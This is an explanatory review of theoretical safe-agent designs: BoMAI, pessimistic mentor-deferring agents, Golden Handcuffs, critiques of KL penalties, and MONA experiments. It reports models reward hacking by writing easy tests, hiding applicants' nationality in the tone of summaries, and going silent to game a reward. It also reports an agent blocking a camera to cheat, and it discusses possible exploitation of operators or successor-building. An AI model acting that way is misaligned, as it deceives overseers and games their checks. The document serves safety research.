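Theorists have designed variants of AIXI that provably avoid some kinds of harm. The proofs rely on exact Bayesian prediction, so they don't automatically apply to a trained network, whose errors may be largest in the unfamiliar situations where safety matters most. Experiments with a related deep RL method are encouraging, but they test a simpler idea on simple tasks.

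An agent that explores everything will probably destroy itself, so the designs for ideal agents leave exploration to a mentor, a person or trusted policy that sometimes chooses actions for the agent. Michael Cohen has worked on all of these designs.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

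BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward. Gaining control of a power station, for example, would earn it no further reward. AIXI maximises reward over its whole lifetime, so it would have a reason to seek power outside the room.

In some episodes a mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions. These exploratory episodes are more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much per episode as the mentor would, and that the expected sum of its squared exploration probabilities is finite. For example, a probability of 1/*i* in episode *i* would meet this condition, and the mentor would then handle about 14 of the first million episodes. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic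 Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on BoMAI, gives the safety result that, under its assumptions, the agent is unambitious in the limit.

The room must not leak information while its door is shut. BoMAI must also initially assign some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy. That requires simulating the entire world and many alternatives, which no computer could do. The safety result also doesn't cover BoMAI's early operation, for which the 2021 paper offers only informal arguments.

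The sealed room also rules out many jobs, such as running a website. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to far outperform people at work it can do through text, such as proposing cancer research. But the operator would have to judge each proposal, so BoMAI could still exploit the operator's mistakes. Developers already train language models in short episodes. But BoMAI's safety argument doesn't apply to an agent with internet access, because such an agent can affect the outside world before its reward arrives.

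### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can act in the outside world but avoids doing anything unprecedented. It selects its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models.

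Suppose a familiar action earns 0.7 under every model. A new action earns 1 under two models, which have probabilities of 90% and 3%, and 0 under a third, which has a probability of 7%. The new action has an expected reward of 0.93, so AIXI would take it. An agent with a 95% setting must consider the 7% model, where the new action earns nothing, so it takes the familiar action. At 85%, it would consider only the most probable model and take the new action.

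Such an agent rarely explores, so it needs the mentor to show it better options. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's expected reward under those models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers events of limited complexity that have never happened before. For any such event, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will probably never be the first to cause it, even if they don't know what the event is. The mentor only has to avoid causing the event, whereas a supervisor with a veto would have to recognise every dangerous action.

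The theorem requires the true environment to be among the agent's models and the true rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The agent can't be computed efficiently, and it avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. Cohen and Hutter also cite 2003 experiments on simpler agents in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains similar results with a simpler design. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards from familiar behaviour, it believes that trying something new could raise its reward only a little but might bring −*L*.

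The agent normally maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. A mentor takes over for one step whenever the best expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random for longer periods so that the agent can learn from them, and these periods become rarer over time.

If the agent gives a probability of *p* to receiving −*L* forever, its expected value is at most

$$1-(L+1)\,p$$

With *L* = 1,000, a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring in a mentor.

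Unprecedented events raise this probability. For every program that has predicted the agent's history correctly, the prior contains a longer one that makes the same predictions until a particular event occurs and then gives −*L* forever. Past observations cannot distinguish the two programs. A similar hypothesis in the dogmatic prior keeps AIXI following a foolish policy, but this one makes the agent cautious.

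Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning never causes an event *E* before a mentor does, provided that

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

*K(E)* is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event, and *C* is a constant that depends on the universal machine. If the two add up to 30 bits, *L* must be at least about a billion, and for a subtler event totalling 100 bits, at least about $10^{30}$. If *L* is 1,000 times the minimum, the theorem also guarantees that the agent's planning causes none of the first 36 occurrences.

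The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. Over *T* steps, the expected number of steps at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than the mentor's grows no faster than roughly $T^{2/3}$. But the constants are so large that, with one mentor, *L* = 1,000, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment of 100 bits, the explicit bound on the agent's shortfall gives no information for the first $10^{25}$ steps.

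The agent would also need a lot of help from the mentor. With the same numbers, it could hand control to the mentor because of low expected value for up to about 6.9 million steps on average. Under the theorem's schedule for random takeovers, the mentor would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth. Few people could choose that many actions, though a policy that can run on a computer could.

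Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. The agent can't be computed, and it may be unable to achieve a beneficial result that none of its mentors could. The mentors must never cause the harmful event, even when they take over halfway through something the agent started. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

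### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers who apply RL to a language model often penalise it for moving too far from a reference model trained to imitate human writing. They hope this will stop the agent from doing things people wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty may not restrain a very capable agent.

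The penalty measures the agent's divergence from the imitator, not from the people it imitates. Suppose a person would never send a threatening message, but the imitator gives one a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule the message out. An agent that matches the imitator, and so sends the message 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

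An ideal Bayesian imitator has this problem in every new situation. For each hypothesis about how a person behaves, it also considers a longer one in which the person behaves the same way until some unprecedented event, then maximises reward. If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator gives this switch a probability of at least about one in a million after the event. An agent can therefore start maximising reward and diverge from the imitator by only about 20 bits in total. Over a million later actions, that averages 0.00002 bits per action.

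Being open to sudden change makes the agent in Golden Handcuffs avoid new situations, but here it lets the agent behave in them in ways no person would. More training data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows with the data, but more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher, while the unmodified model played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They capped the agent's divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) over the whole conversation.

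The agent often learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. It used much of its divergence allowance early to establish this pattern, and staying silent afterwards used very little. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the trained agent's 85% of the time with the 10-nat limit and 89% with the 20-nat limit. In longer conversations with the same limit, silence was at least as common. A low average divergence per word can hide a permanent change in behaviour, so developers should watch the total over a conversation.

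The experiment confirms only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour, but its simplicity didn't come from maximising reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues also did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

They suggest replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of the person. If three models give the threatening message probabilities of 0%, 0.3% and 2%, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's probabilities may then add up to less than 100%, and it asks for help with the remaining probability.

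If the plausible models of the person include the correct one, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict a limit as staying close to the person. The agent might need help often, and nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that any such limit could prevent an agent from performing at the highest level.

### A deep RL method with a short horizon

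BoMAI ignores rewards after the current episode. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to networks that developers can train today. Ordinary RL credits an action for rewards that arrive later. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can still learn to do long tasks.

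Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy and thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.9 for being correct. The program then earns 1 by passing all the easy tests, or 0.6 by passing 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary RL favours easy tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.9 instead of 1.5. MONA counts only the 0.9 that either kind of test earns, so training gives the model no reason to prefer easy tests.

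Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task like this. With ordinary RL, it learned to write easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers kept hidden. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on the hidden tests.

In another task, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

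MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the visible tests and returns stored answers. It also discourages good plans that the overseer can't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts at first, so an overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues thought in January 2025 that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA.

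The overseer also has to judge a plan before seeing its results. When approval depended on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the model again learned to pass on nationality in its summaries.

A trained overseer may be safe but not very useful. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies a small game in which the agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original project's data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary RL. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

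MONA's results support the idea behind BoMAI that an agent has less reason to set up future rewards if it isn't trained to maximize them. They don't test pessimism or deferral. MONA removes only the incentive that comes from RL, so a network that acquired a harmful goal in some other way could still pursue it over many steps.

### Deferring with an imperfect predictor

A trained version of Golden Handcuffs would have to estimate when its expected value had fallen too low. Suwandi calculates how accurate this estimate must be for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Suppose the predictor's probability for any event, under any policy the agent considers, is within *b* of the ideal one. The estimated value can then be wrong by up to (*L* + 1)*b*, even if the agent plans perfectly, because total rewards range from −*L* to 1.

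The trained and ideal agents make the same decision about deferring if the ideal value differs from the threshold by more than this margin. With *L* = 1,000 and *b* = 0.1%, the margin is about 1, so for a threshold of −1, the agents are certain to agree if the ideal value is below about −2 or above about 0.

A developer could raise the threshold by the margin, so that the trained agent defers every time the ideal one would, but it would then ask for help more often. If the margin reaches 2, the new threshold is 1, the highest possible value, and the agent always defers. To avoid this with *L* = 1,000, *b* must be below 0.2%. In the earlier planning example, with a training error of 0.001 bits, the corresponding limit was about 8%, 40 times too high.

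Golden Handcuffs needs a large *L* to protect against complex events, but a larger *L* requires a more accurate predictor. For the 30-bit event, where *L* is about a billion, Suwandi's bound would require a training error below about $10^{-17}$ bits per episode, even if training covered every situation as often as the agent met it. A particular network might still make the right decisions with a larger error, but its training error alone couldn't establish that.

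As in planning, the average error can also be low even when the error is large in situations that were rare in training. An agent is most likely to need a mentor in those situations.

Even if a trained agent defers exactly when the ideal agent does, it may still act unsafely the rest of the time. In Suwandi's example, there are two equally likely environments. Action 0 earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and action 1 does the reverse. Both actions have an expected reward of 0.5, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by taking action 0. If the trained agent estimates action 1 at 0.501, it takes action 1. With a deferral threshold of 0, neither agent asks for help. In the first environment, the trained agent always fails and the ideal agent never does, however small the prediction error becomes.

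The ideal agent would fail in the second environment, so it is safe in the first only because of how it breaks ties. Suwandi notes that the example doesn't contradict the Golden Handcuffs theorem under the theorem's assumptions. But the example means that a developer who has checked a trained agent's deferrals still has to check its other actions.

### What a developer would have to measure

Before relying on any of these proofs, a developer would have to find out the following about the trained system, depending on the design:

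- How far its predictions are from the ideal ones, both over whole episodes and after the rare histories where it should defer.
- How often the agent, or any plan it considers, reaches situations that were rare in training.
- How close its plans come to the best ones under its own predictions, and how far its estimated values are from the deferral threshold.
- Whether its estimated value falls after an unprecedented event. The universal prior ensures this in Golden Handcuffs, but a trained network may not have learned it.
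- Whether the mentors avoid harmful events, including when they take over in a situation they would never have entered themselves.
- Whether information can leave BoMAI's room early, or whether MONA's overseer bases approval on actual results.
- Whether the network pursues the objective in the proof at all, since training may have given it a different goal.

Ordinary tests could help with several of these. For instance, a developer could stage harmless but unprecedented events and record whether the agent asks for help. Developers can't compare the agent's predictions with those of a universal prior, so Suwandi suggests using small artificial worlds with a limited number of tasks, where researchers can calculate the ideal values exactly. These experiments could show how close trained networks come to the worst cases in his theorems, but good results wouldn't guarantee safety in the real world.

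Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing machine-learning methods can be adapted to build something like Golden Handcuffs, if neural networks already approximate Solomonoff induction well enough. They point to work from 2025 that trained pessimism into neural networks for another purpose.

AIXI Labs plans to develop practical versions of Cohen's cautious agents, and says this will need somewhat new machine-learning science. Its launch announcement contains no results. The organisation considers success plausible only if superintelligence takes slightly longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. Even failed prototypes could be useful, because the organisation also intends to attack its own safety measures and look for failures that simpler agents wouldn't reveal.
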